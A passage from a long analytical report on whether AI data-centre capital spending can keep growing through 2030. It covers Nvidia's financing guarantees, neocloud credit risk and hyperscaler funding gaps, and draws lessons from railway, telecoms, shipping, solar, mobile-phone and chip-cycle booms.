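A larger plan has produced little so far. In August, Nvidia and several investment firms announced a programme to raise $500 billion to help customers buy Nvidia's chips. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*, the firms did not commit to raising any money, and nobody expected the first deal to close before 2027.

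The dispute is about how much of the risk Nvidia will carry. It offered to guarantee at most 25 per cent of a project's cost. Its rival Broadcom guaranteed about 85 per cent of a $35 billion deal to supply Anthropic and almost three quarters of a later $63 billion deal. Those two guarantees total roughly $75 billion. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* reports that, according to bankers, Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal or find customers with good credit ratings to back them.

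These guarantees make some of Nvidia's sales weaker evidence of demand, because the buyers might not have been able to borrow without Nvidia's help. Equipment makers also financed their customers during the telecoms boom. But most of Nvidia's sales don't depend on this support. The $32 billion of neocloud agreements is less than 8 per cent of the revenue Nvidia expects in its current financial year, and more than half of its data-centre sales go to hyperscalers.

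Nvidia could afford the losses. Its maximum exposure of $118 billion is less than two quarters of profit at the latest rate, and it would owe the full amount only if every guarantee failed completely. However, it would probably have to pay while its own sales were falling.

Nvidia may now offer less support. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered* reports that even before Huang resigned in November, he told neoclouds to get advance payments from their customers. It also cites a UBS analyst's estimate that a retreat by Nvidia could remove $50 billion or more from the market. The Straits Times reports that Huang returned to the company in late November, which makes its policy harder to predict. A $3.1 billion chip loan in Indonesia had already stalled because Nvidia's guarantee was unfinished and the new export rules required legal checks, according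 to Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny*.

### Who loses if demand disappoints

| Source of money | Who loses first | Who loses next |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | The hyperscaler's shareholders | Bondholders, if the whole company gets into trouble |
| Alphabet's new shares | Its shareholders, old and new | – |
| Leases | The tenant, which still owes the rent | The owner and its lenders, once the tenant can leave |
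| Jointly owned data centres | The tenant, through its rent and its stake | The other owners and their lenders |
| Private credit and bank loans | The project's owners | Funds, banks, buyers of the securities and insurers |
| Chip loans | The borrower's shareholders | Lenders, if the chips are worth less than the debt |
| Supplier guarantees | The supplier's shareholders, up to the agreed limit | Lenders |

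A hyperscaler can repay its bonds with income from advertising, software or shopping even if its AI business fails. A neocloud has no such income, so its lenders are much more exposed to a fall in AI demand.

The losses would also tend to come at the same time, because the same slowdown would hurt tenants, chip prices and guarantors. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm GlobalData warning that chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders could all suffer losses at once. She adds that neoclouds need tens of billions of dollars, mostly borrowed, before they can turn their backlogs into revenue.

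Central banks have similar concerns. *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay đầu tư hạ tầng*, a November 2026 article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, summarises two assessments. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, thinks AI investment relies increasingly on long-term debt and on financing that companies keep off their balance sheets. It warns that risk can spread when banks lend both to a data-centre project and to the investors who hold its debt. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is concerned that complex financing makes AI risks hard to identify and could increase losses if the investments disappoint. These warnings describe the damage a slowdown could do but give little guidance on how likely one is.

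### The funding gap in 2030

To estimate how much outside money a large expansion would need, a forecaster can subtract operating cash flow from capex:

funding gap = capex − operating cash flow

The four companies' capex in the year to September 2026 was about $643 billion. Adding their $62 billion of free cash flow gives operating cash flow of about $705 billion. This is slightly too high, because the capex total includes finance leases that involve little cash at first. But cash flow is still growing, so $700 billion is a reasonable estimate for 2026.

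The table uses the revenue estimate's capex path, which rises from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.19 trillion in 2030. The last column assumes that the companies borrow the entire gap on top of the $700 billion of debt, including Oracle's, that FactSet reports.

| Yearly growth of operating cash flow | Operating cash flow in 2030 ($ billion) | Gap in 2030 ($ billion) | Total gap, 2027–2030 ($ billion) | Debt in 2030 as a multiple of operating cash flow |
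|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,025 | 1,165 | 2,610 | 3.2 |
| 23% | 1,600 | 590 | 1,360 | 1.3 |
| 35% | 2,325 | none (surplus of 135) | none (surplus of 90) | 0.3 |

Operating cash flow would have to grow by about 33 per cent a year, almost as fast as capex, to close the gap by 2030 without outside money. If it grew by 23 per cent a year, the 2030 gap would be twice the $296 billion of bonds that hyperscalers had sold in 2026 by early November, and a third more than the bond sales Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2027. At 10 per cent growth, the gap would be almost four times the 2026 amount. Dividends, share buybacks and repaying old debt would add to these sums.

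Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that, in September, an equity analyst expected the same four companies to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate. That spending figure now looks too low, because their guidance for 2026 plus a trillion dollars in 2027 would already come to $1.73 trillion.

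Investors who expect funding to continue cite the hyperscalers' low debt and real customers. FactSet finds that debt at the four largest is about equal to, or less than, one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Credit-rating agencies typically consider a downgrade when debt minus cash reaches 1 to 1.5 times those earnings. If operating cash flow is used as a rough substitute for those earnings, the companies could finance a threefold rise in spending with cash-flow growth of 23 per cent. Some might be downgraded, which would raise their borrowing costs, but downgrades seldom stop companies from borrowing.

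The opposing case is that this strength is fading and that reported debt leaves out many obligations, such as leases and guarantees, which have grown quickly. Infobae reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities warned that even the largest technology companies could get into difficulty because they back so many projects, though it did not expect an imminent credit crisis. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above speculative grade, citing its capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers.

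The optimists have the better argument for 2027. The four companies would need about $140 billion of outside money if their operating cash flow grew by 23 per cent, or $230 billion if it grew by 10 per cent, and hyperscalers raised more than that in bonds in 2026. Whether the companies can finance the spending in 2030 depends mostly on whether AI brings in enough cash. If operating cash flow grew by only 10 per cent a year, debt would reach 3.2 times cash flow, and lenders would probably refuse to lend more long before then. Financing would therefore make a revenue disappointment worse, because investors would become less willing to lend just as the companies needed to borrow more.

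The neoclouds' troubles could raise or lower hyperscaler capex. Late deliveries would lower it, as they did at Microsoft. But a neocloud's customers may turn to companies that can still pay for data centres, which would raise it. Waters cites a CNBC report that Microsoft is using fewer neocloud suppliers and building more capacity of its own. If others do the same, a credit squeeze could slow spending across the industry while raising the share that the four hyperscalers pay for.

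## Learning from booms that overshot

British railway companies in the 1840s and American telecoms companies in the late 1990s built on technologies that later proved as useful as their supporters hoped. But both overshot, building more capacity than customers would soon pay for at a price that covered its cost, and their investors lost heavily. Investment was slow to fall in both cases, and railway investment kept rising for two years after railway shares peaked. AI in 2026 shares some of the conditions behind these booms, but its customers are still short of capacity. Historians study these two cases because they ended badly, so they are poor evidence of how often booms overshoot, though they help show how it happens.

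### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. Companies had built about 2,000 miles of line by 1843, and a much larger wave of projects followed. A new company needed Parliament's permission to take land, so the miles Parliament approved each year are a good measure of orders for new line. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), and the shares of output are calculated from them.

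| Year | Miles approved | Investment (£ million) | Share of British output | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1849 | – | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 |

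At the peak of Britain's railway boom in 1847, railway companies employed about twice as many construction workers as the British Army had soldiers, according to Odlyzko. The four hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 is about 2.2 per cent of American output. If it tripled by 2030, it would be about 5.4 per cent of that year's output, and some of it would go to data centres in other countries. That is still below the railways' peak share, but the railways' peak lasted only a year.

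### How the railways forecast their traffic

Railway promoters had a disciplined way of predicting revenue. Specialists called traffic takers posted observers on the roads along a proposed route, usually for two weeks, day and night. They assumed eight passengers in a two-horse coach and ten in a four-horse coach, then doubled the total because they expected a railway to attract new travellers. They usually assumed a fare of two pence a mile. For goods, they assumed only that long-distance freight would move from the road to the railway, with no growth.

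The method worked well for the lines that Parliament approved in the 1830s, though mostly by luck. Odlyzko found that 50 per cent more passengers travelled on the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway in the first half of 1843 than the forecast implied, but they paid 35 per cent less per mile and their journeys were 20 per cent shorter. Together these errors left passenger revenue about a fifth below the forecast, and within two years traffic had grown enough to match the forecast almost exactly.

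Promoters advertised passenger numbers, which had exceeded the forecasts, and many investors wrongly concluded that revenue would too. The traffic takers promised profits of about 7 per cent a year on the lines approved in 1845, but enthusiasts expected 10 per cent.

The larger mistake was to judge each railway separately. The forecast for one railway could be reasonable even though the forecasts for all the proposed railways could not come true together. British railways earned about £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko estimates that investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, more than a tenth of the country's output. The railways earned £15 million in 1852.

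Almost nobody did this calculation at the time. Powerful critics of the boom, including *The Times* and *The Economist*, mostly asked whether Britain had enough money, labour and iron to build the lines. They assumed that the finished railways would make good profits, which may even have encouraged people to invest. Much of the debate about AI hardware similarly concerns chips, power and finance, but a build-out that secures enough of all three can still lose money.

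### What investors earned and what they left behind

The next table compares what promoters promised for the new lines with what investors got. Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012) gives the costs and revenues per mile, and his earlier study gives the running costs. The last row uses the midpoint of each range.

| | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 |
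| Yearly revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |
| Yearly profit on the investment | 6% | about 2% |

More than one error caused the poor result. If revenue alone had fallen short, investors would still have earned nearly 4 per cent, more than British government bonds paid. The later lines did worst. The York and North Midland Railway earned 7.65 per cent on lines approved before 1845, 4.15 per cent on those approved in 1845 and 0.07 per cent on those approved in 1846. Similarly, a hyperscaler whose older data centres are full could earn a good average return while its newest investments earn almost nothing.

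Accounting hid the railways' low returns for a while. A company still extending its network could count the revenue from every open section but pay dividends only on the capital for completed branches. Some managers also committed fraud, most famously George Hudson, the "Railway King". Odlyzko argues that fraud concealed the low returns but didn't cause them, and the cost and revenue figures support him.

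Most investors in the British Railway Mania were not amateurs. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) examined the lists of people who had promised money to new railways. Merchants supplied about 31 per cent of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, supplied 1.2 per cent. The top 1 per cent of subscribers supplied almost a third. The expertise of today's hyperscalers is therefore weaker protection against overshoot than it may seem.

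Economic historians disagree about how irrational the investors were. Odlyzko thinks they ignored simple arithmetic available to any newspaper reader. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, found that share prices correctly predicted short-term changes in dividends but not later ones, and concluded that investors acted rationally on short-sighted expectations. Campbell's account is more useful for AI, where contracts likewise provide much information about 2027 but little about 2030.

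The railway network was 2.7 times as long in 1850 as in 1845. Hardly any lines went bankrupt, and almost all stayed open. Enthusiasts had expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850. It peaked within that range, at about 24,000 miles, in the early 1920s, some seventy years later than they had expected.

### American telecoms from 1996 to 2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened America's local telephone markets to more competition just as internet use was taking off. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the start of the telecom boom to 1997. They argue that changes in technology and regulation made the industry's future very hard to forecast, and that the forecasts people relied on were highly inaccurate.

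The most damaging forecast concerned internet traffic. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former head of the American telecoms regulator, later wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* put the measured rate at about 100 per cent a year, which means traffic doubled about once a year.

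The two rates lead to completely different networks:

- doubling every 100 days = 2^(365/100) = 12.5-fold growth in a year, or almost 2,000-fold in three years
- doubling every year = 2-fold growth in a year, or 8-fold in three years

A company that planned three years ahead on the false rate would have expected nearly 250 times as much traffic as it got. The confusion may have arisen partly because some of UUNET's later statements described growth in its network's capacity rather than its traffic. A carrier can add capacity quickly whether or not customers use it. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth myths* that people who repeated the claim never offered hard data to support it.

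Companies spent roughly $100 billion on new long-distance fibre networks in the United States. Reliable figures for how much of this fibre is in use are scarce, but much of what carriers laid around 2000 apparently never carried any traffic. Carriers often buried four empty pipes and pulled fibre through only one. When demand caught up, some pulled newer, better fibre through the spare pipes, so the pipes were more useful to later users than the original fibre.

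The telecoms industry had borrowed heavily to build. Noam (2006) reports that companies around the world accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt, that their shares lost $4 trillion in value, and that capital investment fell by half. Equipment makers suffered most, including Cisco, which wrote down its inventory. The industry stabilised only in 2004.

Internet traffic kept doubling each year after the bust began, but capital spending still fell because companies had already built enough capacity for much more traffic.

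### The order in which the signals turned

Share prices turned first in both booms, and construction turned last.

| Signal | British railways | American telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Peaked in August 1845; down 18% by the end of November | The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 |
| Credit | The Bank of England raised interest rates in autumn 1845; severe panic in autumn 1847 | Riskier companies struggled to sell bonds in the second half of 2000 |
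| Orders | Applications to Parliament peaked in November 1845, approvals in 1846 | Cisco's sales peaked in the quarter to January 2001 |
| Capital spending | Peaked in 1847; down 25% in 1848 | Fell by half during the bust |

Campbell and Turner's index of railway share prices fell by 66 per cent, reaching its low in April 1850. Railway investment more than tripled between 1845 and 1847 while shares were falling. Investors had paid only a 10 per cent deposit when they subscribed and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. Companies also preferred to finish half-built lines for a small return rather than abandon them and earn nothing. In telecoms, the delay between falling share prices and falling spending was shorter. Cisco's sales held up for less than a year after the Nasdaq peaked.

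The lenders who became wary of neoclouds in autumn 2026 may have given an early warning, but the railway record is consistent with capex rising for two more years after such a warning. Falling share prices can also be a false alarm. Railway shares had also slumped in the late 1830s, and the lines then under construction became profitable within a few years. That recovery is largely why investors in the 1840s kept paying.

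Timing matters even more because the working question covers four years. The next table shows how railway investment changed over four years from different starting points.

| Starting year | Investment (£ million) | Four years later (£ million) | Multiple | Outcome on the working question's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 33.1 | 6.6 | Large expansion |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 24.8 | 1.9 | Moderate growth |
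| 1846 | 30.0 | 13.1 | 0.4 | Contraction |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 9.9 | 0.2 | Contraction |

A forecaster in 1846 who correctly believed that railways would transform Britain would still have been wrong to expect more investment in 1850. Growth in spending gave little indication of when investment would fall. It rose by 129 per cent in 1846 and 46 per cent in 1847, then fell by a quarter. Anyone who compares AI with the railways therefore needs to say which year of the railway boom 2026 resembles, and the growth rate of capital spending is not enough to identify it.

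### Why shipping keeps repeating the cycle

Railways and fibre were new, so their builders had little experience to learn from, but shipowners have been through many booms and still order too many ships. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), by the economists Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson, examines dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as coal, iron ore and grain. It uses about 35 years of data, beginning in 1976, on the ships' earnings, second-hand prices and new orders.

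When ships earned a lot, second-hand prices rose and owners ordered many new ships. People who invested at those times later earned poor returns. Greenwood and Hanson argue that this happens because owners expect a surge in demand to last longer than it does and underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response. In their model, fairly small mistakes of this kind were enough to cause large swings in prices and investment.

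An imaginary market shows why the second mistake is so costly. Suppose ten owners have ten ships each, and a ship earns a normal profit of $5 million a year. Demand then rises by 20 per cent. No new ship can arrive for two years, so earnings per ship jump to $10 million. Each owner orders four more ships, expecting them to earn $10 million too, which would be right if the other nine ordered nothing. But all ten order, so the market gets 140 ships when it needs 120, and earnings per ship fall below $5 million.

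Shipping is useful evidence because the cycle has repeated under many conditions, whereas the railway and telecoms booms could each have had special causes. But shipping is a less exact match for AI because demand for it grows slowly, so an excess of ships lasts for years. Demand for computing can grow enough in a year or two to absorb a large excess.

### How small errors become a large excess

In all three industries, builders committed money long before their capacity came into use. Many companies responded to the same high prices or optimistic forecasts, and they expected demand to grow faster than it did. The lead time multiplies the error in the growth rate:

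capacity ÷ need = ((1 + expected growth) ÷ (1 + actual growth))^lead time in years

The table applies the formula to an industry that starts with the right amount of capacity and builds for 60 per cent annual growth. A threefold increase in capex would require users' payments to grow at close to that rate.

| Actual growth | One-year lead time | Two-year lead time | Three-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
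| 50% | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 30% | 1.23 | 1.51 | 1.86 |
| 10% | 1.45 | 2.12 | 3.08 |

With a three-year lead time, an industry that expects 60 per cent growth and gets 30 per cent ends up with 86 per cent more capacity than it needs, even though demand has more than doubled. The formula leaves out debt, which lets companies build more than their own cash would allow and forces them to stop suddenly when lenders lose confidence.

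### Which conditions AI shares in 2026

Hyperscalers can react faster than railway companies could. A railway usually started construction about a year after approval and then took several years to build, much longer than most data centres take. A hyperscaler can also slow its server purchases. This flexibility limits how much a hyperscaler will overbuild, but it shifts the risk to suppliers that are building new factories.

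Parliament received 562 railway applications in 1845 alone, whereas four companies account for much of the spending on AI hardware. A company with a large share of the market should notice that its own building lowers prices, so it has less reason to make the shipowners' mistake. However, Wang and Chen point out that hyperscalers invest partly to avoid losing customers to competitors that build. Each may therefore keep building even if it expects the industry to overbuild. Neoclouds are smaller and more numerous, and they all respond to the same rental prices, so they resemble the shipowners more closely.

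**Debt.** An industry can overshoot without much borrowing: the railways did, even though they raised most of their money by selling shares. The unpaid instalments on those shares kept construction going after confidence had fallen, an effect similar to that of the purchase commitments that AI companies have signed. Neoclouds are much closer to the telecoms companies of 2000 than the hyperscalers are, because they depend far more on borrowing.

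Evidence of growing demand is better for AI than it was for telecoms. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was mistaken, and nobody had data to support it. AI labs, by contrast, report their revenue, and research firms track chip rental prices. Both rose during 2026, which would be unlikely if the industry had a large excess of chips.

These figures show that companies hadn't overbuilt by late 2026, but they don't show that plans for 2029 are sensible. Railways were also busy in 1845, but investors neglected to work out how much revenue all the planned lines would need. For AI, a threefold rise in capex would require users to pay $2.1 trillion a year in 2030. That is less far-fetched than the tenfold rise in revenue that the railways needed, but no hyperscaler has to show that its own plans and its rivals' plans can all succeed at once.

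The railway boom also suggests that revenue is a more reliable measure of growth than usage. Passenger numbers beat the forecasts, but revenue per passenger fell short. The number of tokens that AI models process could mislead investors in the same way, since the price of a token has been falling fast.

### How Wang and Chen judge the comparison

Wang and Chen ask a slightly different question, whether AI is in a financial bubble. They define a bubble as the part of an asset's price that its expected future cash flows cannot justify. Under their method, an analyst would measure how much each company depends on AI, estimate its value from its cash flows, test whether its share price is growing explosively, track publicity and share sales, and check whether its capital spending can pay for itself.

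The test for explosive growth looks at whether a price tends to rise faster the higher it already is. In a simple form, it estimates

change in price = a + b × previous price + error

An ordinary price has a b of about zero. If b is clearly above zero, the price is growing explosively, with earlier growth leading to more growth. Wang and Chen recommend a version that repeats the test over many different periods to find when such growth began and ended. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a company's share price can also grow explosively because its profits do. Nvidia is an example.

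They reviewed other research and company results up to May 2026, without running these tests, and concluded that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They find the strongest support for the leading chip companies, which have large revenues and high margins. They are more worried about highly valued private AI labs, software firms with little profit, and speculative data-centre projects. They compare data centres with the telecoms fibre of the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful, although companies had often financed it in the wrong way and built it at the wrong time.

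Dividing the industry into layers makes sense, and the difference between hyperscalers and neoclouds in the credit markets supports it. But the layers are less separate than the verdict suggests, because the chip companies' revenue depends partly on the labs and data-centre projects that Wang and Chen consider fragile. They recognise this and propose testing whether firms' demand for hardware depends on continued AI spending elsewhere.

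Their approach also concerns share prices more than construction. They cite a 2019 study, co-written by Greenwood, which found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices raises the probability of a crash but not of low average returns. They also use a theory in which the shares of innovative firms rise and fall like a bubble while investors learn how productive a new technology is. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested a related explanation with daily railway share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for it. Railway investment peaked two years after railway shares did, so even correctly identifying a bubble in 2026 would not settle whether AI hardware investment will expand far beyond current chip demand.

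### How long an excess of chips would last

Railway track served passengers for decades after its first owners lost their money. Chips wear out or become outdated within years, so an AI bust would leave less for later users. But about a third of the money goes into buildings and power equipment that newer chips can use, much as new fibre was laid in old pipes.

An excess of computing capacity also disappears sooner because chips have short lives. Suppose companies have 51 per cent more capacity than they need, as in the two-year case above, and use keeps growing by 30 per cent a year. Demand would catch up in about 19 months if companies retired no machines, and in about 11 months if they retired a sixth of them each year. In either case they could stop buying chips until then, so a brief excess could cause a very deep fall in orders.

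Capex could then recover quickly, unlike railway investment, which in 1860 was still a quarter of its 1847 peak. An excess that appeared in early 2028 might be gone by 2029, leaving time for spending to rise again. One that appeared in late 2029 would reduce capex in 2030, even if long-term demand for computing were the same in both cases.

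## Learning from build-outs that were underestimated or only paused

Lists of famous bubbles leave out build-outs that grew far beyond what forecasters expected and those that stopped for a year and then resumed. Solar power and mobile phones both passed most early forecasts, although solar manufacturers lost money. To find out how common each result is, a forecaster must choose the rule for selecting cases before looking at how they ended. Of eight build-outs that meet such a rule, only one had tripled four years later, and three fell by at least 25 per cent in a single year.

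### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual long-term outlook repeatedly showed yearly solar installations levelling off, but installations kept rising. In early 2016 the IEA projected about 50 gigawatts of installations a year, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* shows that by 2018 the projection's starting point had doubled, but the projection was still flat. In 2021 the IEA expected more than 160 gigawatts to be installed in 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*.

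The outcomes from 2022 onwards follow from totals and growth rates in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

| IEA publication | Yearly installations expected (gigawatts) | Outcome (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 50 a year from 2016 | about 135 in 2020 |
| 2018 | about 100 a year for two decades | 244 in 2022, 595 in 2024 |
| 2021 | over 160 in 2022 | 244 |
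| 2022, most ambitious scenario | a peak of 657 in 2040 | 664 in 2025 |
| October 2025 | nearly 600 in 2025 | 664 |

The 2022 figure comes from a review of three decades of IEA outlooks, which researchers at LUT University in Finland summarised in pv magazine. The October 2025 figure comes from pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Different ways of measuring capacity may explain part of the smaller gaps. China reported 277 gigawatts for 2024, measured at the grid connection, but *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2025) estimates that the panels themselves could produce 354 gigawatts.

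Koomey thinks the IEA's model treated government policy as the main or only cause of growth. Yearly installations stayed constant if policy did. But the cost of a solar panel has fallen by 20–25 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled. Suppose builders start with 500 gigawatts, roughly the world total in 2018, and add 100 a year for twenty years. The total grows fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings, so costs fall by 40 to 49 per cent. In the model, this fall in cost would not increase yearly installations. Koomey also suspects that the model arbitrarily limited how much solar power a grid could take.

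The IEA's five-year forecasts for all renewable energy had the same fault as its scenarios. One defence of the scenarios is that they describe what would happen under given policies, but the five-year forecasts were predictions. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) reports that after a record 153 gigawatts of new capacity in 2015, the agency forecast 148 for 2016, 134 for 2017 and 131 for 2018. An IEA official replied that cheap equipment would not be enough without better market rules, and the agency also published a faster case, 29 per cent above its main one.

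Extending solar energy's old growth rate would instead have overestimated its expansion. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year for thirty years and calculated that, at that pace, it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy in 2027. The same trend gives about 10 per cent of all energy in 2025. Solar power met about 9 per cent of electricity demand that year, according to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), and electricity is only part of energy use.

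Growth in solar installations has since slowed, from 85 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025. SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8 per cent in 2026, the first drop in over twenty years, and then to reach 864 gigawatts in 2030. The IEA's newest outlook projects an average of 540 gigawatts a year until 2035, according to pv magazine. Forecasts of flat installations, which were wrong for two decades, could be right for a few years.

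### Why solar manufacturers lost money anyway

Chinese factories can make nearly twice as many solar panels as the world buys, according to Caixin's *China’s Solar Price War Keeps Longi in the Red* (2026). Caixin's *Chart of the Day* (2026) reports that leading Chinese manufacturers may together have lost more than 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) in 2025, a year of record installations. Longi and Trina, two of the largest, had gross margins of about 1 per cent, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that the five biggest companies cut more than 30 per cent of their staff in 2024, and that over 40 smaller ones went bankrupt, were acquired or left the industry.

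Demand for solar panels was far higher than the IEA had expected, but manufacturers had built for even more. Jäger-Waldau puts the capacity of the world's panel factories at 1,390 gigawatts in 2024, although many of the older production lines could no longer compete. Builders installed 597 gigawatts that year. Suppliers can therefore overbuild even when demand far exceeds forecasts.

Falling prices also kept solar spending from growing as fast as installations. In 2024 installed capacity rose by 41 per cent but investment by only 23 per cent. Evans cites the research firm BloombergNEF, which describes the years after 2011 as a time when the world spent the same and installed more. The working question is about dollars, so if AI followed solar's path, with far more computing at much lower prices, the answer could easily be no.

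### What AT&T was told about mobile phones

In the usual story, the consultancy McKinsey told the American telephone company AT&T in about 1980 that there would be only 900,000 mobile phones by 2000, and AT&T abandoned the business. Accounts differ on whether the forecast covered the whole world, as in So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), or only the United States, as in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*.

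There is better evidence that the forecast came from AT&T itself. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, says that around the time of its break-up AT&T predicted about 1 million subscribers in 1999. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* says the entrepreneur Craig McCaw found a forecast of 900,000 American subscribers in documents AT&T had filed with the telecoms regulator. Sisodia, a business professor writing in the 1990s, attributes the forecast to AT&T's Bell Labs. None of these accounts reproduces the original document. AT&T very probably made a forecast of this size, but there is no firm source for McKinsey's part in it.

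The story is also misleading about why AT&T left. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn’t* (1999) reports that AT&T handed its mobile operation to the regional Bell companies when it broke up. McCaw saw an opportunity in the same low forecast. He bought licences at about $4.50 per person living in the area, and by 1989 he was paying $350. AT&T later bought his company for $11.5 billion.

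Other forecasts from the period are easier to check. In 1980 Motorola projected that ten large American markets would have 207,399 phones in 2000, according to Time's *Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be in 2000*. The whole country had 109 million users in 2000. *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996), an International Telecommunication Union paper, collects later forecasts from the trade press.

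| Forecast | Made in | Number expected (million) | Outcome (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European users of the GSM digital standard by 1995 | 1991–92 | 1.9 | over 7 by mid-1995 |
| European subscribers by 2000 | 1991–92 | 11.5–20 | over 19 by mid-1995 |
| World subscribers by 2000 (Motorola) | 1991–92 | 100 | over 600 |
| World subscribers by 2000 (five organisations) | 1995 | 200–350 | over 600 |

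The total for 2000 comes from the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*. The last row is the most useful for judging AI forecasts. By 1995 forecasters knew their earlier numbers had been far too low and had raised them, but even the highest new forecast for 2000 was more than 40 per cent too low. They expected growth of 24 to 36 per cent a year, and actual growth was about 50 per cent. This supports raising the analysts' current AI forecasts by more than seems comfortable. Growth in mobile subscriptions had also slowed before 1993 and then sped up again, as digital networks opened, new companies entered and prices fell.

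Mobile operators made good profits, unlike solar manufacturers. Kelly attributes this to demand that exceeded the operators' business plans. Hausman's account suggests that limited competition also helped, since the American regulator licensed only two companies in each area, while anyone could build a solar factory. AI chip design is closer to the licensed mobile market because few companies can do it well, but any neocloud that can borrow can enter the computing rental market.

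### How caution caused a chip shortage and then a glut

When car factories closed in spring 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to makers of laptops, phones and games consoles, which people were buying to use at home. Car sales recovered within months, but chip factories were full, and a chip takes about three months to make. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage reduced 2021 vehicle production by 7.7 million.

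With delivery times of about half a year, many companies then overcorrected by ordering more chips than they needed and holding larger stocks. In 2022 people bought fewer laptops and phones, so manufacturers stopped ordering chips and used up their stocks. The Semiconductor Industry Association's figures show the swing in world chip sales.

| Year | World chip sales ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|
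| 2020 | 440 | +7% |
| 2021 | 556 | +26% |
| 2022 | 574 | +3% |
| 2023 | 527 | −8% |
| 2024 | 628 | +19% |

In mid-2021, an observer could see from idle car factories that the chip shortage was real, but couldn't tell how many orders would remain once it ended. Total chip sales also masked large differences between types of chip. Memory sales fell by almost 30 per cent in 2023, while sales of AI chips were rising rapidly. The industry could also build too little for AI. If hyperscalers cut their orders in 2027 because of a weak quarter, their suppliers could cancel factories that the industry would need in 2029.

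### Three pauses in the present industry

Nvidia's first glut began in late 2018. Cryptocurrency miners had been buying its gaming cards, and when cryptocurrency prices collapsed, shops were left with too many. Nvidia's revenue fell by 31 per cent in one quarter, from $3.18 billion to $2.21 billion, and took until mid-2020 to recover. Its data-centre sales also fell, by 20 per cent over two quarters, as cloud companies paused their purchases. Someone reading those results could reasonably have concluded that the gaming cards would sell eventually, since people were still playing games, but would have found no sign of a boom in AI.

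The second glut had a similar cause. Between the quarters ending in April and October 2022, Nvidia's revenue fell by 28 per cent, from $8.29 billion to $5.93 billion, and it took charges of about $1.3 billion in one quarter, mostly for unwanted inventory. This time data-centre sales were almost flat, at about $3.8 billion a quarter. They slipped to $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023, then reached $10.3 billion two quarters later.

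The hyperscalers paused at about the same time. According to Vanguard, their capex fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, then rose to $241 billion in 2024. Much of the 2023 decline came from Amazon, which was building fewer warehouses after expanding heavily during the pandemic, so the total overstates the pause in data centre spending.

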